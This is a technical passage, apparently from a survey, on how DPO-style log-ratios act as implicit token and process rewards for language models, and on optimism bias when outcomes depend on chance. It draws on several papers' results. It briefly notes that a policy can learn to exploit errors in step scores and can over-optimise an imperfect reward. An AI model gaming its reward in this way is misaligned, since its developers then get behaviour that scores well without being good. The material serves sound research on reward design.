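β log( π*(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

Reinforcement learning researchers call the right-hand side an advantage. It measures how much the choice of token changes the value. (Rafailov and colleagues fold the reference model's log-probability into the reward, so their Q* looks slightly different.)

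Suppose responses A and B from the first worked example begin with the same token and C begins with another. With β = 1, the values and log-ratios are:

| Choice | Value before | Value after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening that A and B share | 1.03 | 0.50 | −0.53 |
| The opening of C | 1.03 | 2.00 | 0.97 |
| A's ending | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| B's ending | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

B's two log-ratios add up to its log-ratio reward, −0.03. They also show that B has a poor opening and a good ending.

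Calling the log-ratio an "advantage" can mislead. An ordinary advantage compares an action with the policy's average action, so it averages to zero over the policy's choices. The log-ratio instead compares a token with the exponential mean over the reference model's choices. In the example, it averages 0.26 over the trained model's opening tokens, so a typical choice looks better than average.

These advantages do not depend on when the reward arrives. Moving reward from the last token of a response to the first changes no advantage, as long as each response's total reward stays the same. So in principle, judgements of whole responses are enough to determine the credit for each token.

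Rafailov and colleagues illustrated this using a model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. One post described a job interview in which the writer had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000. The researchers changed a correct summary to say that the offer was $250,000 and the job was in management. The per-token log-ratios changed at both errors and barely changed elsewhere. The researchers call this evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies.

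The researchers also used the model's probabilities to search for better summaries. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step, is equivalent to a search for high penalised reward if the model is optimal for that reward. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which they associate with over-optimising an imperfect reward.

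Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model's token choices are optimal for some reward, much as almost any model matches the tilted form for some reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses this result to treat the difference between the log-probabilities of two base models, Llama and Gemma, as a reward, and looks for the words that score highest and lowest. Very improbable tokens made the raw differences hard to use, so the paper weights each difference by the token's average probability under the two models. The models' log-ratio is an optimal advantage for some reward even though nobody trained either model to improve on the other.

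### The prefix identity

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proved a result that needs no assumption about how πθ was trained. They define the score of a prefix as the sum of its tokens' log-ratios:

q(prefix) = β log( πθ(prefix|x) / π0(prefix|x) )

Their Proposition 3.1 states that this equals the exponential mean of the log-ratio reward rθ over the reference model's completions:

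q(prefix) = β log E[ exp(rθ(x,y)/β) ]

The proof takes one line. Since exp(rθ/β) is the ratio πθ(y|x)/π0(y|x), its average over completions is

[πθ(prefix)/π0(prefix)] × Σ π0(rest|prefix) × πθ(rest|prefix)/π0(rest|prefix) = πθ(prefix)/π0(prefix)

because the sum reduces to Σ πθ(rest|prefix), which is 1. For an empty prefix, this is the unit-mean constraint of the previous section.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the prefix score is a Q value, "an exact expectation of outcome reward". The outcome reward in that phrase is rθ, the model's own log-ratio, and the identity holds however badly rθ matches the truth. Suppose the reference model writes a certain prefix with probability 0.4 and then finishes with a right or a wrong answer equally often. Someone trains a perverse model that writes the prefix with probability 0.2 and then answers wrongly 90 per cent of the time:

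| Completion | π0 | πθ | πθ/π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Either (the prefix) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The prefix's ratio of 0.5 is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, so its score accurately summarises a reward that favours wrong answers. Whether a prefix score tracks correctness therefore depends entirely on whether the response scores do.

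### An average that leans towards the best outcomes

The exponential mean can be far from the ordinary mean. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the trained model has reached the tilted distribution for this reward. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05. The table gives the value of a prefix for different success rates of the reference model's continuations. The log-ratio score equals this value minus β log Z(x), which is the same for all prefixes of responses to a given prompt.

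| Success rate | Ordinary mean | Exponential mean, β = 1 | Exponential mean, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A prefix that succeeds 1% of the time scores 0.77, and one that succeeds 50% of the time scores 0.97. Anyone who read these scores as success rates would greatly overestimate both prefixes.

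They make sense on a logarithmic scale. The last column is almost exactly 1 + 0.05 log p for every success rate p in the table. A step that raises the success rate from 1 to 2 per cent therefore gets as much credit as one that raises it from 50 to 100 per cent.

If exp(r/β) really is proportional to the probability of an event, the exponential mean is also the right average to take. The probability of success after a prefix is the average, over completions, of the probability of success given each completed response. Averaging exp(r/β) does exactly this, so

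exp(q(prefix)/β) = P(success | prefix) / P(success | prompt)

where both probabilities assume that the reference model writes the rest. A reading that is legitimate for whole responses is therefore legitimate for prefixes too. As with whole responses, recovering the success rate itself also requires the overall success rate for the prompt.

### Success rates of sampled continuations

One can also estimate the success rate directly. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a prefix as the probability that the final answer is correct given the problem and the steps so far. Math-Shepherd, a widely used method, has a model finish the solution several times from each step and checks the answers. The step's "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any of them does.

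The labels are noisy and take a lot of computation to produce. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 extra samples. A prefix with a true success rate of 50 per cent gets a soft label with a standard error of 18 percentage points. The hard label is 1 for 8 per cent of prefixes with a success rate of 1 per cent, for 57 per cent of those with a rate of 10 per cent, and for nearly all of those with a rate of 50 per cent. Yuan and colleagues estimate that Math-Shepherd took about 39 times as much computation for data and training together as one version of their log-ratio method, and between 40 and 147 times as much as another, depending on the amount of data.

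They also argue that log-ratio scores could be more accurate. They reason that hard labels overestimate the value of a prefix, while soft labels underestimate it because a weak model seldom solves a hard problem. They prove that the exponential mean lies between the ordinary mean and the maximum, approaching the ordinary mean as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks, and suggest that it could reduce both errors.

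This argument does not hold if the target is the reference model's own success rate. The soft label is an unbiased estimate of that rate, however weak the model is, while the exponential mean at β = 0.05 is off by 0.76 in the 1 per cent row of the table. Soft labels are too low only by the standard of a stronger solver, and using a small β does not make the score match what that solver would achieve. The limits also require the response rewards to stay the same, up to an offset, as β changes, so the model must be retrained for each β. For a given pair of models, changing β multiplies every score by the same factor and does not bring any prefix closer to either bound.

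### Correctness labels and the unit-mean constraint

One training method in *Free Process Rewards* uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. The method treats σ(rθ) as the probability that a response is correct and compares it with a label of 1 or 0. This lets developers train on single labelled responses instead of pairs, but it conflicts with πθ being a probability distribution.

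Suppose a prompt has two responses, each with reference probability 0.5, and raters accept each 90 per cent of the time. An ordinary classifier would give both a score of log 9 ≈ 2.2, since σ(2.2) = 0.9. At β = 1, that would require πθ to make both responses nine times as probable as π0 does, for a total probability of 9. The ratios must average 1, so a fit that treats the two responses alike leaves both ratios at 1. Both scores are then 0, and the model's predicted probability of acceptance is 50 per cent. Treating the responses differently increases the loss.

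The conflict is worse at the β of 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues used. Since πθ/π0 averages 1 over the reference model's responses, at most a tenth of those responses can have a ratio above 10. A ratio of 10 gives a score of only 0.05 × log 10 ≈ 0.12, and σ(0.12) is 0.53. So at most a tenth of the reference model's responses can receive a stated probability above 53 per cent, even if all of them are correct. A small training set can hide the problem, because the network can raise the scores of all the correct responses in it by lowering the scores of responses outside it.

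The outcome is better when the checker always gives the same verdict on the same response. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses that are correct. With unlimited samples from π0 and a sufficiently flexible network, the loss is lowest when πθ is the reference model conditioned on being correct, which gives wrong responses no probability and makes every correct response 1/p times as probable as under π0. Any probability left on wrong responses adds to the loss and is unavailable to correct ones. Raising a correct response's probability also has diminishing returns, so it is best to raise them all by the same factor.

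The number σ(rθ) is still not a probability of correctness. At β = 1 it is 1/(1 + p) for every correct response, which is 0.53 if the reference model solves the problem 90 per cent of the time and 0.99 if it solves it 1 per cent of the time. But for a prefix, πθ/π0 is now exactly the success rate after the prefix divided by the success rate before it, which is the meaning sought in the previous two subsections. Automatically checked mathematics is therefore a strong case for reading prefix scores as log-probabilities, provided that training gets close to the optimum. One can test this by having the scorer solve problems, because a scorer that had reached the optimum and generalised to new problems would never give a wrong answer.

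### Choosing among 64 solutions

Yuan and colleagues trained scorers on 33,000 mathematics problems, with eight solutions to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the reference model. For each of 500 test problems, they sampled up to 64 solutions, scored every step, and picked the solution whose lowest step score was highest. They repeated this with solutions from three generators, models from 2023 and 2024 that solved 10, 45 and 63 per cent of the problems in a single attempt. The first column of results gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions, averaged over the generators, and the second gives the scorer's accuracy when it solves the problems itself:

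| Scorer | Best of 64 (%) | Solving alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained, by log-probability | 47.2 | 45.2 |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 52.7 | 25.8 |
| Log-ratio, NCA | 51.6 | 35.6 |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy | 49.4 | 28.6 |
| Log-ratio, KTO | 45.5 | 46.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | 49.5 | – |

The losses NCA and KTO also fit the same log-ratio. DPO and NCA beat Math-Shepherd, and cross-entropy matched it using a small fraction of the resources. Training the DPO scorer further on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it.

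The last column shows that the trained models were far from the conditioned reference model. Cross-entropy training should have made the model more likely to write correct solutions, but its accuracy fell from 45 to 29 per cent. The only scorer that got better at solving problems was the worst at choosing between solutions. So the log-ratios were not useful for ranking because πθ had become the posterior given correctness; their usefulness had some other source.

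A further experiment casts doubt on the value-function explanation. Yuan and colleagues dropped the reference model at test time and ranked solutions by log πθ alone. The DPO scorer's accuracy was 52.9 per cent, against 52.7 with the reference model, and 52.6 when the reference model was left out of training as well. They justify this by treating the missing reference model as a uniform distribution, whose log-probability is a constant that cancels. But a uniform distribution over tokens contributes a constant for each token, so it cancels only between steps of equal length. With a uniform reference model, the identity would also average over random strings of tokens, so the score would no longer be a value under any realistic continuation, yet it ranked solutions about as well.

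*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later reversed part of the result. It trained both kinds of scorer on Math-Shepherd's solutions, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. When choosing among 8, 32 or 64 solutions, Math-Shepherd averaged 53.8 per cent accuracy, while the cross-entropy log-ratio scorer averaged 49.6, slightly below the 50.2 from taking the most common answer. For the weakest generator, the log-ratio scorer's accuracy fell from 19.0 to 17.6 per cent as the number of candidates rose from 8 to 64, while Math-Shepherd's rose from 24.6 to 33.2.

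The log-ratio scorer was better than Math-Shepherd at finding mistakes in ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which annotators have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. It had an F1 score of 32.5, against 27.8 for Math-Shepherd. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the accuracy in locating the first error in flawed solutions and the accuracy in recognising correct solutions. Jia and colleagues attribute Math-Shepherd's weakness here to its labels, which measure how often later steps succeed and so make the actual error hard to locate. They think the flaw in log-ratios is that adding up the steps gives each one equal credit for the outcome. Their own method, which gives more weight to the steps that look most likely to be wrong, scored 40.2.

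### Whether the credit is weakly identified

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains only the log-ratio of a whole response, while users read off scores for its parts. Many ways of dividing the total among tokens would fit the same outcomes, so the credit for each step is "weakly identified".

The prefix identity limits this claim. The log-ratios of all possible responses determine their probabilities under πθ, and a prefix's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that begin with it. Fitting every response exactly therefore determines every prefix score. In practice, prefix scores can vary because real data cover only a few of the possible responses.

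For example, suppose the reference model writes one of two opening steps, A or B, and then one of two endings, c or d, all with equal probability. The only training example is Ac, and two models both fit it with a ratio of 2:

| | Ac | Ad | Bc | Bd | Opening A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio if the credit goes to A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ratio if the credit goes to c | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The models differ on opening A, but they also differ on three unlabelled responses. A label for Ad would be enough to choose between the models. The same lack of information causes likelihood displacement, and what a network predicts where labels are missing depends on how it generalises.

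Gao and colleagues fill this gap by training on every prefix. For each sampled solution, they take the average log-ratio per token up to each position, multiply it by β, and train the model so that the logistic function of the result predicts whether the finished solution was correct. A prefix gets the label 1 if the continuation that followed it succeeded. Such a prefix may still contain mistakes, since some solutions recover from early ones, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. With enough samples, the average label of a prefix is its success rate.

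On ProcessBench, the method improved the average F1 score for all four base models they tested:

| Base model | DPO | Cross-entropy on whole responses | Training on every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |

The gains shrink to about three points for the largest model. ProcessBench is also a harsh test for these scorers because its solutions lack the tags, such as ASSESS or VERIFY, that marked each step in their training solutions. Gao and colleagues suggest that training on whole responses encourages a network to rely on such formatting, which would fit the failures on paraphrases that Razin and colleagues found. When choosing among solutions in the training format, the prefix-trained scorer beat the others by only 1.8 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.1 for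 Qwen3-8B.

Besides training on prefixes, the method also divides by length, raises β from 0.05 to 10, and requires the scores of successful and failed solutions to clear a margin on either side of zero. Without the margin, the F1 for Qwen3-0.6B was 37.0, so the margin accounts for about two points of the gain.

The results also depend on how each step is scored. The table uses the step's own log-ratio. Using the log-ratio of the whole prefix instead, as Yuan and colleagues do, lowers the three results for Qwen3-0.6B to 23.2, 23.8 and 32.1. The prefix-trained model still scores highest, but the cumulative score is worse at locating errors, even though the model was trained to predict the length-normalised version of that score. We would expect this from a value function, because a mistake shows up as a fall in value, while the level of the value also reflects the problem's difficulty and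 the earlier steps.

Even this scorer does not output probabilities of success. Gao and colleagues say so, citing the margin and their training on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, which hides the true success rate. The unit-mean constraint is another obstacle. The success rate before a token is the average of the success rates after each possible token, so the ratio of the new rate to the old one always averages 1, as πθ/π0 must. But a logistic function requires the odds of success, and the ratio of the new odds to the old ones need not average 1. If every opening token leaves a 90 per cent chance of success, πθ cannot favour all of them, so the conflict in the two-response example also arises at the first token.

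### Process rewards during training

Log-ratio process rewards are attractive for reinforcement learning because developers can keep updating them using only fresh outcome labels. Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, PRIME, in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME trains a log-ratio scorer alongside the policy (the model learning to solve problems) and combines the scorer's rewards for individual tokens with the usual reward for a correct answer. Cui and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.1 per cent on reasoning benchmarks over the model before reinforcement learning. That figure includes the effect of the outcome reward.

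Gao and colleagues' experiments come closer to isolating the process reward. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 3.6 | 9.3 | 28.7 |
| Outcome reward only | 14.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 | 33.5 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 3.9 | 9.2 | 34.4 |
| Outcome and prefix-trained rewards | 16.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 36.3 |
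| The same, with updates to unsampled tokens | 16.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 37.7 |

PRIME was slightly better than the outcome reward alone for the two Qwen models and slightly worse for the two Llama models. A cross-entropy scorer used in the same way as the prefix-trained one left Qwen3-0.6B at 13.3 per cent, below the result with no process reward. In the last row, training also rewards or penalises tokens that were likely under the policy but not generated. This requires no extra generation because the scorer already assigns them probabilities.

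Rewards for single tokens predict success very poorly. Gao and colleagues cut solutions off at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens, and completed the solution once from each. Across 2,500 such branches, the accumulated prefix value predicted the outcome moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The new token's log-ratio had a correlation of 0.02 with the outcome, within sampling error of zero. A low correlation is partly unavoidable. If the choice of token typically changes the success rate by two percentage points, even a perfect estimate of that change would have a correlation of only about 0.04 with a single success or failure. Gao and colleagues conclude that token rewards are a local training signal and should not be read as estimates of the final result.

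Adding up many noisy step rewards creates another risk. The survey describes how errors in later steps accumulate, so the policy can learn to produce steps whose scores are too high. Log-ratios partly protect against this because the rewards from any point to the end always add up to the response's total score minus the prefix's score, so splitting a solution into more steps does not raise the total reward. The total score can still be wrong, however, and a policy can exploit that error.

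A prefix score describes what happens when the reference model completes the response, but as the policy changes, its completions stop resembling those of the original reference, π0. Gao and colleagues therefore use the most recent version of the policy as the reference. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 15.2 to 16.7 per cent and that of Llama-3.2-1B from 3.8 to 4.8 per cent. Changing the reference changes every reward, so the scorer has to keep training against the new one. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also uses the latest policy as the reference, for models that act over several turns. It trains its scorer on pairs of whole trajectories and notes that PRIME works only when outcomes are either right or wrong.

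Frequent updates can also destabilise the scorer. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a scorer updated without correction soon became no better than chance, because easy prompts produced almost only correct answers. One of their two remedies adds the log-odds of the policy's success rate on the prompt inside the logistic function. They present this as a way to handle unbalanced labels, but it also supplies the constant that normalisation removes. In the earlier example, where raters accept each of two responses 90 per cent of the time, both scores have to be 0, and adding log 9 gives the correct 90 per cent.

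*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges the steps of AI agents that browse websites or call software tools. It uses the log-ratio of the probabilities given by a publicly available model trained with reinforcement learning and by that model's own base model, so it needs no separate scorer. On several benchmarks, the log-ratio was better than measures of the model's confidence at picking the best of eight attempts, predicting failures and locating faulty steps. It also beat purpose-built reward models. The paper proves that the log-ratio is exactly the optimal advantage, even when tool results are random.

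The proof assumes that the trained model is optimal for the KL-regularised objective. Many training methods have no explicit KL penalty and instead clip each update, which Oh and colleagues argue keeps the model close to its reference. But closeness does not make a model optimal for the task's reward, since a model that had barely trained would also be close. Without the optimality assumption, the log-ratio is still an advantage for some reward, but that reward may reflect more than the task, because a public model and its base differ by all the training in between, including training in style and formatting. The log-ratio's success at scoring steps is therefore an empirical finding, and it depends on practical choices. Oh and colleagues found that the reference should be neither too close to the trained model nor too far from it. They also combined token scores by summing, averaging, weighting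 by position or taking extremes, and used whichever worked best for each task.

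## Optimism when outcomes are partly chance

When an agent calls tools or talks to users, its success depends partly on events outside its control. If it chooses actions by conditioning on success, it overestimates the chance that those events will go well. This is optimism bias: the agent overvalues risky actions because it treats luck as partly under its control. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the reward measures.

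### Two ways to value a risky action

Levine derives two rules for the value of an action. Both work backwards from the last step, and both are given here at a temperature of 1. Let P(O|s,a) be the probability that this step and all later ones are optimal, if the agent takes action a in state s. The current step contributes exp(r(s,a)), and the rest depends on which state s′ the environment produces:

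P(O|s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) × E[ P(O|s′) ]

The average is over the environment's possible next states. Let Q(s,a) and V(s′) be the logarithms of the two probabilities. Taking logarithms gives the optimistic backup:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[ exp(V(s′)) ]

This is an exponential mean over chance outcomes. The previous section took exponential means over the model's own continuations, which the model can choose.

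The other rule comes from maximising expected reward minus the KL penalty while the environment keeps its true probabilities. The agent can change its own choices, at the price of the penalty, but it cannot change what happens next. The next state therefore enters as an ordinary average, which gives the fixed-dynamics backup:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[ V(s′) ]

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that are equally likely under the reference model. Action A always earns −1. Action B earns 0 or −10 with equal probability. The optimistic backup gives B a value of log(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰) ≈ −0.69, which is better than −1, while the fixed-dynamics backup gives it −5.

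| Policy | Probability of B | Average reward | Average of exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | −3.00 | 0.43 |
| Conditioning | 0.58 | −3.30 | 0.44 |
| Fixed dynamics | 0.02 | −1.07 | 0.37 |

Conditioning earns a lower average reward than no training at all.

### How conditioning chooses its luck

The derivation of the tilted distribution in the first section also explains the optimistic backup, with the environment in place of the language model. For any distribution p over next states,

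log E_p[ exp(V) ] = max over q of { E_q[V] − KL(q‖p) }

So the optimistic backup is the highest value an agent could get if it could replace the environment's true odds p with any odds q, after subtracting the KL divergence between them. For action B, the best q lowers the probability of the bad outcome from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 22,000. The KL divergence is then log 2 ≈ 0.69, which accounts for B's whole loss of value. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, B would still be worth −0.69.

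In the real environment, the bad outcome still happens half the time. Levine traces the risk-seeking to this mismatch and removes it with structured variational inference. Variational inference approximates a complicated distribution with the closest member of a simpler family, and the structured version fixes some parts of that family in advance. Here the target is the posterior over trajectories given that every step was optimal. Each member of the family combines a policy with the environment's true transition probabilities, so only the policy can vary.

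If a distribution keeps the true transition probabilities, they cancel in its KL divergence to the posterior, because the posterior contains them too. Minimising the divergence therefore maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty on the policy, which gives the fixed-dynamics backup.

The result approximates the posterior, but the approximation can be poor. The same calculation gives a lower bound on log P(O). In the example, P(O) under the reference model is 0.43, but the best bound corresponds to a probability of only 0.19.

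### When the optimism is correct

Suppose the rewards in the example are minus the hours of delay that each action causes, so A always causes one hour and B causes none or ten. If every hour is equally bad, A is better, because its average delay is one hour and B's is five.

Suppose instead that the task has an unknown deadline and that the time left, like the budget in the earlier example, follows an exponential distribution, here with an average of one hour. The probability of meeting the deadline after a delay of d hours is then exp(−d). Action A meets the deadline with probability 0.37 and B with probability 0.50. B succeeds more often, so it is correct to rank it higher, since a ten-hour delay is no worse than any other way of missing the deadline.

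In the deadline case, the error comes from the fixed-dynamics backup, which averages log-probabilities. The resulting policy chooses A 98 per cent of the time, which lowers the success rate from the reference model's 0.43 to 0.37. This kind of error can be arbitrarily large. If a tool crashes once in a thousand calls and a crash makes success impossible, the log-probability of success after a crash is minus infinity, which makes the average minus infinity too. The agent would then never use a tool that works 99.9 per cent of the time. The correct method is to average the probabilities of success over the chance outcomes, then use the logarithm of that average as the action's reward.

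The optimistic bias arises when r is a utility whose average matters. If exp(r) is the true chance of success, averaging the exponentials is correct. O'Donoghue and colleagues raise a separate objection about whether the posterior represents a belief that an action is optimal.

Even when the reward is a true probability of success, conditioning on success can lead an agent that makes several choices in a row to choose badly. Suppose the agent can either query a server that works half the time or do a calculation itself, which the reference model gets right 40 per cent of the time. If the reference model picks each option equally often, conditioning on success makes the agent pick the server 56 per cent of the time. But conditioning also makes the agent calculate correctly every time it chooses to calculate, so calculating is the better choice. The first choice counts the reference model's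 mistakes in the same way as the server's failures, although training can remove only the mistakes.

### Where chance enters language model training

These issues don't arise when a model only generates text, because each token leads to only one next state. log E[exp V] then equals E[V], so the two backups agree. For agents, Oh and colleagues place the randomness at the token that ends each turn, when the environment adds a user's message or a tool's output to the text.

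Chance can affect most of an agent's attempts at a task. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office with thirteen tools. Each tool call had a 25 per cent chance of a fault, such as an error, an outage or outdated data, and about three quarters of episodes had at least one fault. Other agents can also introduce chance. A noisy grader adds chance after the last token, so even a plain text response can have a random reward.

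Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises an average, so it does not become optimistic in these settings. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the objective for agents is still expected reward, taken over multi-turn trajectories. Some methods estimate this average turn by turn. *Turn-PPO* (2025) treats each turn as one action and trains a second network to predict the rewards from that turn onwards, and *RTPO* (2026) defines the value of a turn as an expectation over what follows. Both follow the pattern of the fixed-dynamics backup.

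Optimism also arises when developers select trajectories by their outcomes and train the model to imitate them, because the selected trajectories contain more good luck than the model will have later. If developers keep every trajectory that passes a yes-or-no test, the model learns to favour actions in proportion to their success rates, which is conditioning on a real event. But if they keep trajectories with high numerical rewards when they care about the average reward, they make the same mistake as with action B.

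### Policies conditioned on a high return

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied an extreme version of this selection in return-conditioned policies. Such a policy learns from recorded trajectories to predict the next action from the state and the return, which is the total reward that followed. To use the policy, someone asks for a high return and the agent takes the actions the policy predicts. A well-known example is Decision Transformer, which uses the architecture behind language models.

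Their simplest test has three actions, which appear equally often in the recorded data. The safe action always returns 1. The first gamble returns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the second also loses on average. Among trajectories with a return of 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the first gamble. An agent that copies these proportions gets an average return of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 ≈ −0.17, however much data it has. The network's predictions are correct, since the safe action is twice as likely as the first gamble to return exactly 1, but looking only at trajectories with that return excludes those in which the gamble lost.

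They then prove that, with unlimited data, a policy of this kind can reliably achieve its goal if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. Structured variational inference imposes this condition as a constraint. Conditioning on a return usually violates it, because a good outcome is evidence that chance events in the environment were favorable.

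Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with a quantity that has this property. One network learns to sort trajectories into clusters that help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's next state. ESPER then computes the average return in each cluster and trains the policy to predict actions from that average. In the gambling test, a good cluster contains every trajectory with a given action, including the losing ones.

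Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that learns values instead of imitating selected trajectories. The best possible average is 1 in every test:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

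In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20 per cent chance of being unable to use the rightmost column, and some of the data came from a player that always dropped its pieces there. The size of the gap here is unclear, because the discussion of the results gives Decision Transformer's average return as at most 0.2, not 0.8. In the game 2048, increasing the data twentyfold to 5 million frames did not help the return-conditioned agent, which is what the theorem predicts.

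### Luck in multi-turn preference training

DPO has a related problem when it compares whole trajectories. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi et al., 2024) adapted DPO to models that write code, read the output and continue. At turn h, the model writes a_h given the state s_h, and the environment returns an observation, which leads to s_{h+1}. After H turns, the trajectory has a total reward u, and raters' preferences between trajectories follow the Bradley–Terry model.

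The optimal policy at each turn is a tilted distribution with Q in place of the reward, so

β log( π*(a_h|s_h) / π0(a_h|s_h) ) = Q(s_h,a_h) − V(s_h)

At the last turn, Q is u. At earlier turns, Q is the expected value of the next state, E[V(s_{h+1})], as in the fixed-dynamics backup. Adding up all the turns and solving for u gives

u = β Σ log( π*(a_h|s_h) / π0(a_h|s_h) ) + V(s_1) + C

C = Σ ( V(s_{h+1}) − E[V(s_{h+1})] ), summing over turns 1 to H−1

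The sum of log-ratios is the reward that DPO uses. V(s_1) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two trajectories for the same prompt. The term C is the gap between the value of the states reached and the value expected beforehand. In a deterministic environment these are equal, so C is zero. Otherwise C differs between trajectories and does not cancel. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the size of C is at most four times the square root of the sum, over turns, of the variance of V(s_{h+1}).

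Each summand in C has the form of the luck term in *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024). That paper treats the environment as a second agent, "nature", and splits a return into the average return, the effects of the agent's actions (skill) and the effects of nature's moves (luck).

Consider an agent that asks a clinic for an appointment. The clinic either accepts or refuses, with equal probability, and the agent then tells the user, "The clinic's reply is attached." The reward is 1 for an appointment and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent writes at the end. Two trajectories with exactly the same actions can then have different rewards:

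| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-ratio under the optimal policy | same | same |
| Luck term C | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward u | 1 | 0 |

Raters prefer the accepted request with probability σ(1) = 0.73, but the DPO formula predicts 0.50 for the optimal policy. Training can reduce this discrepancy only by making the policy worse. The request has the same log-ratio in both trajectories, so it cancels. The closing message follows a different reply in each, so training makes it more probable after an acceptance and less probable after a refusal. At β = 0.1, the ratio of the first probability to the second must grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to fit the preference rate. If the model already writes the message almost every time after an acceptance, nearly all of that change has to come from making a good message less probable after a refusal.

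Luck also distorts comparisons between different actions. Suppose raters compare actions A and B from the earlier example after seeing the outcome, the agent has no further choices, and β = 1. Raters prefer B with probability σ(1) = 0.73 when it earns 0 and almost never when it earns −10, so B wins 37 per cent of comparisons overall. DPO trains the agent to choose B 37 per cent of the time, whereas the optimal policy chooses it 2 per cent of the time. The logistic function limits how much one terrible outcome can count against an action, because the probability of winning a comparison cannot fall below zero.

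For random environments, Xiong and colleagues propose training a network to estimate V, estimating C by sampling, and adding the difference in C between the two trajectories to the loss as a margin. In the clinic example, the margin is 1, so the formula predicts 0.73 without changing the optimal policy. They leave this approach to future work and note that it blurs the distinction between direct preference learning and conventional reinforcement learning.

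Their own experiments did not need the correction, because code written by a model normally gives the same output each time it runs. Accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on grade-school mathematics problems and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on harder competition problems. The formula is riskier for agents in less predictable environments. The method in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* ranks the trajectories in each training pair by outcome, so luck can determine which one counts as better.

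Oh and colleagues derive the same leftover term for single tokens and conclude that log-ratios no longer reveal the reward when the environment is random. As the previous section noted, the log-ratio still equals the optimal advantage, which compares expected values and so excludes luck. The log-ratio is therefore suitable for judging decisions, but limited in how well it can identify successful trajectories.

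They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on each of two small games and using its log-ratios to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 starting positions. In Sokoban, where moves always have the intended effect, the chosen attempt succeeded every time. In FrozenLake, where the intended move succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, the method did better than a random choice but fell far short of always picking a success. We would expect such a gap even with a perfect advantage, since the attempt with the best decisions can still fail by chance.

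### Separating decisions from luck

Recent methods for training agents try to estimate how much each decision changed the expected outcome. The most direct approach is to average over repeated attempts. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge to pick out a segment of a trajectory that may have mattered. It then runs new continuations from the start and the end of the segment and uses the difference in success rates as the segment's credit. This prevents a single lucky result from deciding the credit, but running the continuations takes more computation.

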